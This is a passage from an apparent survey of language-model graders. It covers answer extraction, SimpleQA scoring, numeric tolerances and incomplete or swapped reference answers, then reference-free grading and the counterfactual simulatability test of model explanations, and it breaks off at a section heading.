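Nearly all the disagreements seem to come from extraction. When the response boxed its answer or contained only the answer, GPT-5 and the rules disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses. The other 463 disagreements came from rules that took a number from an answer-like phrase or from the last line. These rules had typically picked up an intermediate result where GPT-5 had extracted the real answer, so GPT-5's error rate on these responses may be well below 0.69%.

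But this check covers only whole-number answers, which are the easiest to compare. It leaves out the 112 problems with fractions, decimals, expressions or other answers, which are the reason for using a model at all. It also leaves out the 24,641 responses from which the rules recovered nothing, and these are likely to include the messiest ones. The 99.31% shows that GPT-5 reliably finds a whole number in a long response and compares it correctly. Graders do much worse on VerifierBench, a collection that includes many disputed cases.

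### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

A grader with only the labels "correct" and "incorrect" has to mark "I don't know" as incorrect. SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 benchmark of short factual questions, avoids this by adding a third label, "not attempted". A response is "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference, even with hedging. Any other response is "not attempted", including refusals and answers too vague to contradict the reference.

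SimpleQA computes two percentages from these labels: the share of all questions that the model got right, and the share it got right among those it attempted. The combined score is their harmonic mean. If C, I and U are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, this works out as

$$F = \frac{C}{C + I + U/2}$$

A wrong answer therefore counts twice as much against the model as a refusal. A model with 40 correct, 40 incorrect and 20 unattempted answers scores 44.4%. Had it answered those 20 questions wrongly, it would have scored 40%. The formula still rewards a good deal of guessing, since an extra attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F, or 22% for this model.

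The distinction between "incorrect" and "not attempted" therefore affects the score even though neither label earns credit, and a grader that confuses them will favour either models that tend to guess or models that tend to decline. Analyses that need a yes or no for each answer lose this distinction. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 28 models on SimpleQA and two other benchmarks using a table of ones and zeros, which has no separate value for a refusal.

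### Answers more or less precise than the reference

The matching prompt of Chandak and colleagues accepts "Labrador" when the reference is "dog", because a Labrador is a dog, but rejects "dog" when the reference is "Labrador". This is a sensible default, but the extra detail in a more specific answer can be false. If the question asks what kind of animal was in a photograph, the reference is "dog", and the animal was a poodle, then "Labrador" contains everything in the reference but is wrong. A grader that only checks whether the response covers the reference cannot detect this error. Feng and colleagues handle this with a separate check for false statements about the thing asked, which applies even to responses that match the reference.

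An answer can also be right when it is less specific than the reference. In the data that Feng and colleagues used, one question was where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference answer is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, but the human annotators accepted a system's answer of "Melbourne". How precise an answer needs to be often depends on what a reasonable person would have wanted to know, and the reference is only one person's guess at that.

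### Several right answers

Some questions have many right answers, but the key stores only one. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a graph (a network of points and links) with some property, such as containing a cycle. It is easy to check a response directly by looking for a cycle. Comparing it with a stored graph is much harder, because the same graph can come with its points in any order. The comparison is also pointless, because a completely different graph might be just as good. For such questions, a judge without a reference or a short program works better than a matcher.

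For ordinary questions, the author of the answer key can list every acceptable answer or rewrite the question until only one answer is acceptable. SimpleQA took the second approach, asking for questions with a single short answer that wouldn't change over time.

The response may also offer several answers. The matching prompt allows extra answers as long as they might be correct, so a model could pass by naming every plausible candidate. Feng and colleagues score a response 0.25 out of 1 if it offers several candidates without choosing one. Their annotators judged about 69% of such responses correct, so both rules will sometimes be unfair.

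### Units and rounding

A response of "101.3 kPa" matches a reference of "1 atm", but a grader has to convert the units to recognize the match. If the question asked for the pressure in atmospheres, the response arguably hasn't followed the instructions. The grading prompt needs a rule for this case, because different graders will otherwise decide it differently.

Rounding needs a tolerance, and Chandak and colleagues define theirs as

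$$\frac{|r - g|}{(r + g)/2} < 0.01$$

where $r$ is the response and $g$ the reference. For a reference of 50, this accepts 50.4 and rejects 50.8, which the 2% tolerance of Abdaljalil and colleagues would accept. SimpleQA goes by the last significant figure of the reference instead. If the reference is 120k, then 124k is correct, although it is off by more than 3%.

No single percentage suits every number. A relative tolerance doesn't work when the reference is zero, because the formula above gives 200% for any positive response, so even 0.000001 fails. NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a documentation page on checking answers, solves this by recommending an absolute tolerance alongside the relative one. For years, a relative tolerance can be too loose. The difference between 1912 and 1930 is less than 1%, so a program that applied the formula to dates would accept 1930 as the year the Titanic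 sank. A language model will usually reject that answer, but it is more reliable to say in the prompt that years must match exactly.

### When the reference is incomplete

One question that Feng and colleagues used asks for the largest city in Ohio. A system correctly answered "Columbus", but the stored answers are all versions of "Cleveland", which was once the largest. Exact match and a language model told to go by the stored answers both gave the response 0.

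Cases like this were not rare. The answers came from the dataset behind *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, which labels answers correct or incorrect based on the references. Feng and colleagues had annotators look up the facts instead, and estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were correct. Only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

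Because of this asymmetry, graders that rely on the same list tend to err in the same direction. In an earlier sample from the same dataset, 26 correct answers were labeled incorrect. Language models given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while models given retrieved facts averaged between 0.65 and 0.78.

One might hope to fix this by running the grader several times, or by using several graders and taking the mean. Feng and colleagues split the error on an answer $i$ in run $r$ into two parts:

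$$s_i^{(r)} - Y_i = b_i + \varepsilon_i^{(r)}$$

A grader's score is $s = Y + b + \varepsilon$, where $Y$ is the true label, $b$ is the grader's average error on that answer and $\varepsilon$ is the error that varies between runs. Averaging four independent runs halves the typical size of $\varepsilon$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. Suppose the correct answer is "Columbus" but the reference says "Cleveland". If three different models compare the two and return 0, their mean is also 0. A model that knows the correct answer might overrule the reference, but it would then be ignoring its instructions. Human labels can correct a benchmark score for this bias, provided that the people check answers against the facts rather than the reference.

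### How a one-sided error changes a decision

Feng and colleagues show that these errors can reverse a choice between methods, whereas they might not matter much if they only lowered every system's score by the same amount. The researchers had two models answer questions and state their confidence, then compared several ways of adjusting the stated confidences. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better.

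In one example the model was 100% confident in a correct answer, and an adjusted rule lowered this to 72%. With the true label of 1, the raw confidence has an error of 0 and the adjusted one an error of 0.28² ≈ 0.08, so raw is better. Exact match marked the answer wrong. With a label of 0, the raw confidence has an error of 1 and the adjusted one 0.72² ≈ 0.52, and now the adjusted rule looks much better. In general, for two rules $a$ and $b$ with confidences $p_a$ and $p_b$, the grader's errors shift the difference between their Brier scores by

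$$-2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai} - p_{bi})(s_i - Y_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of each answer. An error has no effect where the two rules agree. When a grader's only errors are false negatives, each one favours the rule with less confidence in that answer, so the errors add up if one rule is consistently more cautious.

On the 141 answers mentioned earlier, the rules chosen using exact match looked 0.239 better than raw confidence when scored by exact match, but were 0.103 worse when scored with human labels. If a system showed only answers with a confidence of at least 80%, these rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones.

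The size of this effect is uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the study with 255 new questions, the chosen rule was again worse than raw confidence, but by only 0.017, and the 95% interval included zero.

### Grading against facts as well as references

To get around incomplete references, Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm. It writes search queries from the question alone, retrieves passages from Wikipedia and condenses them into a short note. The answer under test plays no part in the search, so it can't steer the evidence. A language model then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the entries into a score:

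| What the form records | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, none chosen | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference, or is more precise and consistent with it | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Vaguer than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the items asked for, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different from the references, note silent | 0.75, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the model itself thinks it correct, is unsure, or thinks it incorrect |

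A false statement about the thing asked multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is 90% the resulting score and 10% the model's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. "Columbus" scores 1.00 because the note supports it, even though it doesn't match a reference. "Melbourne" scores 0.98 for a similar reason.

Feng and colleagues fixed FactForm's design, then tested it on 998 new answers, 400 of which people labelled. They averaged two errors, the mean score given to wrong answers and the amount by which the mean score for correct answers fell below 1. FactForm's average was 0.077. The best of eight other graders, a language model that saw the references and answered yes or no, had an average of 0.112. FactForm's error was much lower on correct answers (0.082 against 0.198) but higher on wrong ones (0.073 against 0.027).

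The notes also cause errors. One question asks which number on the Beaufort wind scale is a gale. The answer is 8, but a loosely worded note described a gale as spanning 8 and 9, so the wrong answer "9" scored 0.98. In another case, the form rejected "New Zealand Cricket" as the team known as the Black Caps because the references name the national cricket team and the model treated the two as different.

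FactForm's extra steps can increase error when the references are good. On the answers labeled correct in the dataset, the simple yes-or-no grader had an error of 0.192, against 0.244 for FactForm. FactForm's advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-6.1 Terra in place of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on the answers that all the model graders scored, FactForm's error was 0.071 and the reference-only graders' was about 0.05, a difference that could be due to chance. FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer, though at a third of a cent, the price will rarely affect the choice of grader.

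## Keeping the grader's own knowledge out of the verdict

A grader that accepts the correct answer "Columbus" when the reference wrongly says "Cleveland" is right about the answer but has ignored its instructions. Relying on its own knowledge in this way causes errors when that knowledge is out of date, or when a benchmark deliberately uses a false reference answer to test whether models follow a text.

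A grader that compares an answer with a reference usually reads the question too, and reading a question tends to make a language model recall an answer of its own. Nothing in the model's design keeps this background knowledge (also called parametric knowledge) out of the comparison. Developers also train models to correct false statements, which probably makes a false reference harder for the grader to accept.

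### What grading prompts say about background knowledge

The prompt in *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of graders for hard maths problems, states that the reference is correct and "should be treated as authoritative". The grader extracts the final answer, compares it with the reference and ignores how the response got there. The prompt for *Humanity's Last Exam* instead tells the grader not to solve the problem or argue for another answer, since doing so would bring in background knowledge. The SimpleQA prompt has detailed rules for typos, rounding and hedging, but none for a reference that looks false.

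With the authoritative wording, Qwen3-32B disagreed with rule-based matching on 0.087% of responses to competition problems with whole-number answers, and the rules were right in every disagreement. The reference answers were correct, though, so this result shows little about how the model grades when it thinks a reference is wrong.

Another prompt from Zhou and colleagues, for grading without a reference, gives the opposite instruction. The grader must first write its own answer, then judge the response by comparing the two. A model may therefore have to use its knowledge under one prompt and suppress it under the other.

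### The swapped-reference experiment

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders follow a reference that conflicts with their own knowledge. They took questions from four datasets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine), SciQ (science exam questions), PopQA (facts about well-known and obscure things) and FreshQA (facts that may change). For each question, they replaced the original reference with a false one and had GPT-4o write two answers, one that agreed with the original and one that agreed with the replacement.

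This gives four pairings. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference is the actor Bing Russell:

| Reference | Answer under test | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan (original) | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan (original) | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Bing Russell | Correct |

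The right verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the reference. Each pairing gives a share of right verdicts, which can be written $p$ with two letters, the first for the reference and the second for the answer ($o$ for original, $s$ for swapped). Accuracy under a reference is the average of its two shares, and the accuracy gap is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p_{oo} + p_{os}}{2} - \frac{p_{so} + p_{ss}}{2}$$ A grader that followed every reference would have a gap of 0. One that graded purely from memory, and remembered correctly, would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones, for a gap of 100 points.

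A random swap takes another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person's name for another's. A plausible swap is a believable mistake written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" for what Iceland is made up of (the original reference is "volcanoes"). For the plausible swaps, Lee and colleagues kept only false references that all thirteen graders rejected as answers to the question. All graders got the SimpleQA prompt. On SciQ the results were:

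| Grader | Original references | Random swaps | Gap, random swaps | Gap, plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 48.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 41.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 42.3 | 15.1 |
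| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 49.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 3.5 |

The "original" column comes from the random-swap runs. Most graders did worst on SciQ. GPT-4o's gap with random swaps was 37.3 points on NQ-Open, 32.8 on FreshQA and 27.1 on PopQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that PopQA is easier because it consists largely of "who" questions, which still make sense with another person's name as the answer. They think SciQ is harder because it tests stable facts that the models know well.

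### Which graders have the problem

Across the four datasets, GPT-5 lost between 0.4 and 2.8 points with random swaps and at most 1.3 with plausible ones. These drops are small, yet Lee and colleagues write that all of their graders show substantial drops, and they call the problem a fundamental limitation of current graders. It is hard to see how a limitation can be fundamental if one of the thirteen graders mostly lacks it.

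They also say that larger models do no better. This holds for the ten graders without built-in reasoning, which all lost between 41 and 60 points on SciQ with random swaps, and Qwen-2.5-72B did worse than Qwen-2.5-7B. But of the two "think" models, which reason at length before they answer, the one with 4 billion parameters lost 40.0 points and the one with 30 billion lost 13.8. GPT-5 also reasons. Trained reasoning may help when the model is large enough, but three models are too few to be sure, and GPT-5 differs from the others in many other ways.

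Many people still grade with smaller or older models because they are cheap. Chandak and colleagues found near-human agreement from Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off, while a closely related model scored 54.7% here. These results are compatible because Chandak and colleagues mostly used correct references, and a small grader can be excellent with those yet unreliable when a reference contradicts its own knowledge.

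Accuracy alone hides what the graders did. With random swaps on SciQ, the share of right verdicts under the swapped reference was:

| Grader | Answer repeats the false reference (should pass) | Answer is true and contradicts the reference (should fail) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o rejected most of the true answers and most of the answers that repeated the false reference, as though an answer had to be true and also match the reference. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted most answers of both kinds, as though either condition was enough. Only Qwen-2.5-72B looks much like a grader that works from memory, and even it passed nearly half of the answers that repeated the false reference. "Ignoring the reference" is therefore too simple a description, at least for GPT-4o, which would have passed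 the true answers if it had ignored the reference.

If a benchmark had some wrong references, GPT-4o would tend to fail every model on those items, whatever its answer. Qwen-3-4B-think would tend to pass both models that answer correctly and models that repeat the reference's mistake.

### Whether memory is the cause

There is some good evidence that background knowledge causes these errors. Lee and colleagues swapped in the names of very famous or very obscure people, and the gap was much larger for the famous ones. This makes sense because a grader's background knowledge contradicts the claim that Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man, but gives it little reason to reject the same claim about somebody obscure. The gap was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is likely to remember less well.

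Another test is less convincing than the researchers think. They picked questions on which the grader's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the grader's answer the new reference. The accuracy gap between the original and new references almost disappeared, which they took as a sign that graders follow instructions well when the reference agrees with their beliefs. But on these questions the original reference contradicts the grader's belief. If that conflict alone caused the errors, accuracy should have been clearly lower with the original references than with the new ones.

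One possible explanation is that the grader may have held its belief only weakly, since these were questions on which it disagreed with the key. In some cases the two answers are also close in meaning, as with "separationism" and "secularism" for the separation of church and state. Either way, a difference between the grader's answer and the reference doesn't seem to be enough, and the grader probably has to be confident that the reference is false.

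### What a better prompt can do

Lee and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. One version warned that the reference might differ from the model's own knowledge, and told it not to use "outside knowledge, web access, or personal beliefs" to override the reference. Another included worked examples in which a false reference decided the verdict. A third asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and a fourth took the majority verdict over several such runs. They also tried an older grading prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues. These are the gaps, in points:

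| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA prompt | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Stronger instruction | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, majority verdict | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |
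| Older prompt | 34.0 | 22.9 | 74.3 | 44.0 | 42.9 | 21.1 |

The stronger instruction cut the gap by about a third when the swaps were random, but barely changed it when they were plausible. Worked examples helped very little and sometimes made results worse.

Lee and colleagues use the older prompt to show that the problem isn't limited to one wording, but the wording does affect its size. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap ranged from 34 to 74 points depending on the prompt, with the same model and the same answers. A gap of 74 means GPT-4o got at most 26% of the verdicts right with the swapped references, which is worse than rejecting everything. It must have passed many true answers that contradicted the reference.

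Reasoning had mixed effects. It widened the gap for random swaps on NQ-Open and SciQ, and slightly on FreshQA, but narrowed it for plausible swaps on every dataset. To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from random-swap runs where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. All 50 appealed to background knowledge. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer repeated the error and that the right answer was Shere Khan, so it marked the answer wrong even though it matched the reference exactly.

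Writing out its reasoning seems to let the model check the reference as well as the answer. When the reference is absurd, the model finds a definite error and acts on it. It is less likely to object to a plausible reference, so it uses the reasoning to compare the answer with the reference more carefully. The model's explanations support this account for absurd references. For plausible ones it is a guess, because Lee and colleagues didn't examine cases in which reasoning had corrected a verdict.

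On PopQA, however, reasoning reduced the gap even with random swaps. This may fit the same account, because a wrong person's name is often less absurd than a wrong scientific term. Reasoning also doesn't always hurt when the reference is absurd. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 28.9 points for Qwen-3-30B and 7.2 for its "think" version. Asking GPT-4o for a few lines of explanation evidently differs from using a model trained to reason. Lee and colleagues didn't test reasoning together with the stronger instruction.

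A simpler remedy for many of these errors is to rely less on the language model. Some of the errors involve answers that state the reference outright, and a program that searches for the reference string would have caught most of those before they reached GPT-4o. Leaving the question out of the prompt might also help by removing what triggers the recall, but some comparisons depend on the question, for instance when it specifies the units. Lee and colleagues suggest training graders on cases where the reference conflicts with the model's memory.

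### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) come to a more worrying conclusion about strong models in *Task Matters*. They first established what each of six models believed by asking each question in several wordings and keeping only consistent answers. Then they showed the model a passage that agreed with or contradicted its belief. If a model believed that a boulder had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the planet's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. The model explained its reasoning and chose one of four answers.

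When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than if the passage agreed with them, the largest such gap of any model in the study. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with passages that agreed with its beliefs, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones.

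This last drop, which Sun and colleagues call the steepest among their models, is evidence against their suggestion that bias in graders may get worse as models advance. GPT-5.2 went wrong on the memory task because it followed the prompt over its own knowledge. A grader that did the same would follow a false reference, as a reference-based grader is supposed to do.

The 31-point gap is more relevant, and it looks hard to reconcile with the 2 or 3 points that GPT-5 lost as a grader. But the tasks differ. Answering from a passage takes reading and some inference, while a grader only has to notice whether two short answers match. Sun and colleagues also tested an easier task, copying a sentence out of the passage, and contradictions made little difference there. For a strong model, grading against a short reference may be closer to copying than to answering. Neither study tested GPT-5.2 as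 a grader, so it's also possible that it is worse than GPT-5 at setting aside its own knowledge.

Sun and colleagues tested only one grader, GPT-4o, on 50 answers. Its average kappa with the human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. In one disagreement, the question asked whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference was "Yes". The answer being graded also said yes, but it recommended sandpaper and motor oil, following a bad passage. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. GPT-4o was right about the advice, but its task was to check the answer against the reference.

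Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage several times made models follow it more closely, often as effectively as adding an explanation did. Repeating the reference in a grading prompt would be easy to try. But a model that believes whatever is in its prompt is easier to manipulate, and a grading prompt also contains the response being graded. Favoring the prompt over the model's own knowledge is also not always right. A model that stands in for a human observer needs some background knowledge, and a forecasting prompt may allow knowledge only up to a certain date.

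### When the reference is wrong

Overruling the reference has so far counted as an error by definition, but a grader may be right to overrule a real answer key, because the key can itself be wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions of MT-Bench had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

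They also measured what a bad reference does. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with model answers, and experts marked 1,200 responses to these and to 40 corrected MT-Bench questions. Five models then graded the responses with different references. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer itself, the graders' agreement with the experts was:

| Reference | Cohen's kappa |
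|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference did far more harm than an irrelevant one, presumably because the graders mostly followed it and marked correct responses wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found some cases in which a grader identified the error and gave the right verdict despite the reference. More often, a grader that passed a response against a wrong reference had made a mistake, such as stating that the two agreed when they didn't.

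Lee and colleagues would count those overrulings as failures, while Krumdick and colleagues count them as successes. Whether a grader should be free to overrule the key depends on which of them is more often wrong when they disagree. Suppose 5% of 1,000 references are wrong, and a grader that answers 80% of the questions correctly uses its own answer whenever it disagrees with the reference. If the errors are independent, it will correct about 40 bad references and overrule about 190 good ones. With 15% bad references and a grader that is right 95% of the time, it will correct about 140 and overrule about 40. A grader should therefore get this freedom only if it is more reliable on the subject than whoever wrote the key, in which case the key may be unnecessary.

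Limiting when the grader can overrule the key is better than letting it do so freely. Feng and colleagues found that a match with the reference is much stronger evidence than a mismatch, so a grader should trust matches and turn to outside facts when an answer doesn't match. GPT-4o did the reverse in the swapped-reference experiment, where it mainly rejected matches. Retrieved passages are a safer source of outside facts than the grader's memory because a person can read them.

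Krumdick and colleagues told their human annotators to grade as if the reference were correct and to record any suspected error in a notes box. A grading prompt could likewise ask the model for a verdict that follows the reference and, in a separate field, any doubts about the reference. Somebody could then check the flagged references and correct the answer key, and the verdicts would stay consistent in the meantime.

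### Grading with no reference

When there is no reference, background knowledge is all the grader has. Krumdick and colleagues split their results by whether the grader had answered the question correctly when it was the one being tested. When the models graded one response at a time, the kappas with the experts were:

| Grader | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer as reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer as reference | Could not answer: human reference |
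|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a human reference, a grader's verdicts were not much better than chance on questions it couldn't answer itself. Having the grader write its own reference didn't solve the problem, because that reference was usually wrong in the same way as its judgement. Graders were also more lenient with their own wrong responses than with other models' wrong responses, especially without a human reference.

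These figures probably overstate somewhat how much the human references help. The experts were given the same references and told to follow them, so a grader with the reference was reproducing a judgement based on it. Krumdick and colleagues also dropped the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict. But only a very large bias could explain a rise from 0.16 to 0.81.

Without a reference, newer reasoning models grade more accurately than models without built-in reasoning, but they still accept many wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues tested graders on 3,740 responses to hard maths problems, half of them correct. Excluding the graders they had trained for the task, models without built-in reasoning got between 55% and 69% of the verdicts right, and reasoning models between 74% and 79%. Qwen3-32B, which had almost never disagreed with the rules when it had a reference, got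 78.1% right. It recognised 88.2% of the correct responses but only 68.0% of the wrong ones.

The instruction to answer first accounts for some of that. When the prompt asked Qwen3-32B to rate the response instead, it caught only 56.1% of the wrong responses, while its accuracy on correct ones stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues think that writing its own answer first protects the model from being misled by the response. Answering first helped most of the models they tried, though GPT-4.1 did slightly worse. It can only help if the grader can solve the problem.

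Other studies, including one by Chandak and colleagues, have found the same leniency. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied it in three languages. They tested what the graders knew about the task and how much their verdicts changed depending on whether and where a reference answer appeared.

If a person can't give the grader a reference answer, relevant facts are the next best thing. On one set of 500 test pairs, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a grader's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and on faulty answers) was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with background facts in the prompt and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage arises because the correct answers in this test repeat it, which makes them easy to recognise.

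That advantage disappears when many outputs are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tested graders that looked for errors in 310 summaries. Graders given a reference summary flagged more of the correct sentences as errors, perhaps because a good summary can include things the reference leaves out. The increase was statistically significant under one way of scoring (p = 0.047) but not under another (p = 0.133), so the harm is uncertain. For such tasks, a list of facts or criteria is probably a better guide than a single reference answer.

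## Standing in for people who predict what a model will answer

A simulator predicts what a model will answer, based on how the model explained an earlier answer, whereas a grader judges an answer the model has already given. Researchers use these predictions to test explanations, because a good explanation of one answer should help an observer guess the next. People are the obvious observers because they are the ones who read the explanations, but testing each explanation takes several guesses, and paying people for thousands of guesses is expensive, so a language model often makes the predictions instead.

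### How the test works

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed a version of this test that many later studies adopted. They call what it measures counterfactual simulatability. A counterfactual here is a related question, different from the one the model explained. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions whose answers the explanation should make predictable.
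3. An observer reads the original question, answer and explanation, and predicts the answer to each related question or reports that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The first model answers the related questions, and the researchers count how often the predictions were right.

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. An observer who takes this at face value will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model answers that penguins can't, that answer is correct, but its explanation for eagles was misleading because the model doesn't apply the rule it gave.

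GPT-4 did much the same when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly isn't hard to find there.

Chen and colleagues score explanations in two ways. Precision is the share of predictions that turn out right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

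Here $C^*$ is the set of related questions for which the observer could predict an answer, $h(x')$ is the prediction and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. If the observer can predict answers to six of ten questions and is right about five, precision is 5/6, or 0.83, since the calculation leaves out the other four questions.

Generality measures how varied the predictable questions are:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over pairs in } C^*$$

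The function $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions are, for instance by the words they share. "All birds can fly" supports predictions about many animals, so it should score higher than a remark about eagles' wings. The two scores barely correlated in the data, so an explanation that covers more questions isn't reliably more or less precise.

To check the test itself, Chen and colleagues made models explain the answer they had *not* chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can at least detect very bad explanations. They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with precision (about 0.01), although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.39). A grader that copied human ratings of explanations would therefore miss what this test measures.

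### Whose knowledge fills the gaps

An observer usually has to combine the explanation with some knowledge of the world. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the observer follows the explanation wherever it applies, even if it is wrong, and uses human common knowledge only for what the explanation leaves out.

In one example from the simulator prompt, the model claims that an elephant weighs about 1 pound and so couldn't easily defeat a 20-pound macaque. The simulator must then predict whether the model will say that an elephant can defeat a tiger. To follow both parts of the rule, it should accept the absurd weight for the elephant, take the tiger's weight from common knowledge, and predict "no". When the explanation doesn't help predict the answer, the simulator should decline to make a prediction. For example, a claim that citrus can grow in Ulaanbaatar doesn't show what the model thinks about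 palm trees.

Like a grader given a false reference, a simulator has to set aside its own answer, or it can make misleading explanations look good. In the penguin example, a simulator that ignores the explanation and answers from memory will predict "no". If the model also answers "no", the prediction is correct, and the explanation gets full credit for a rule the model didn't follow. Because strong models answer most questions correctly, a simulator can often predict their answers just by answering the questions itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states this problem in its subtitle, "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations". *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tries to prevent it by reminding the simulator in the prompt that the tested model isn't always accurate.

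Even a simulator that follows the rule perfectly can have problems. In another prompt example, a model explains that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so the bird couldn't balance a scale with a pea on it. The related question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. A dollar bill weighs about 1 gram, so an observer who knows this will predict "yes".

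But the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. If the model believes that a bill weighs 2 grams, it will answer "no", and the test will count the explanation as imprecise even though the model compared the weights exactly as it said it does. If it answers "yes", the prediction succeeds partly because the observer and the model both know what a bill weighs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to argue that questions too far from the original mainly test world knowledge.

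Chen and colleagues knew that a model's beliefs might differ from a person's, but they chose human knowledge because finding out what the model believes about every question would take too long. This is defensible if the aim is to learn what people would wrongly expect of a model. It is harder to defend when a language model does the predicting, because it fills the gaps with its own knowledge. That knowledge may be closer to the tested model's than to a person's, especially if a model is predicting its own answers. The explanation would then look more useful than a person would find it.

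### Whether GPT-4 could replace the observers

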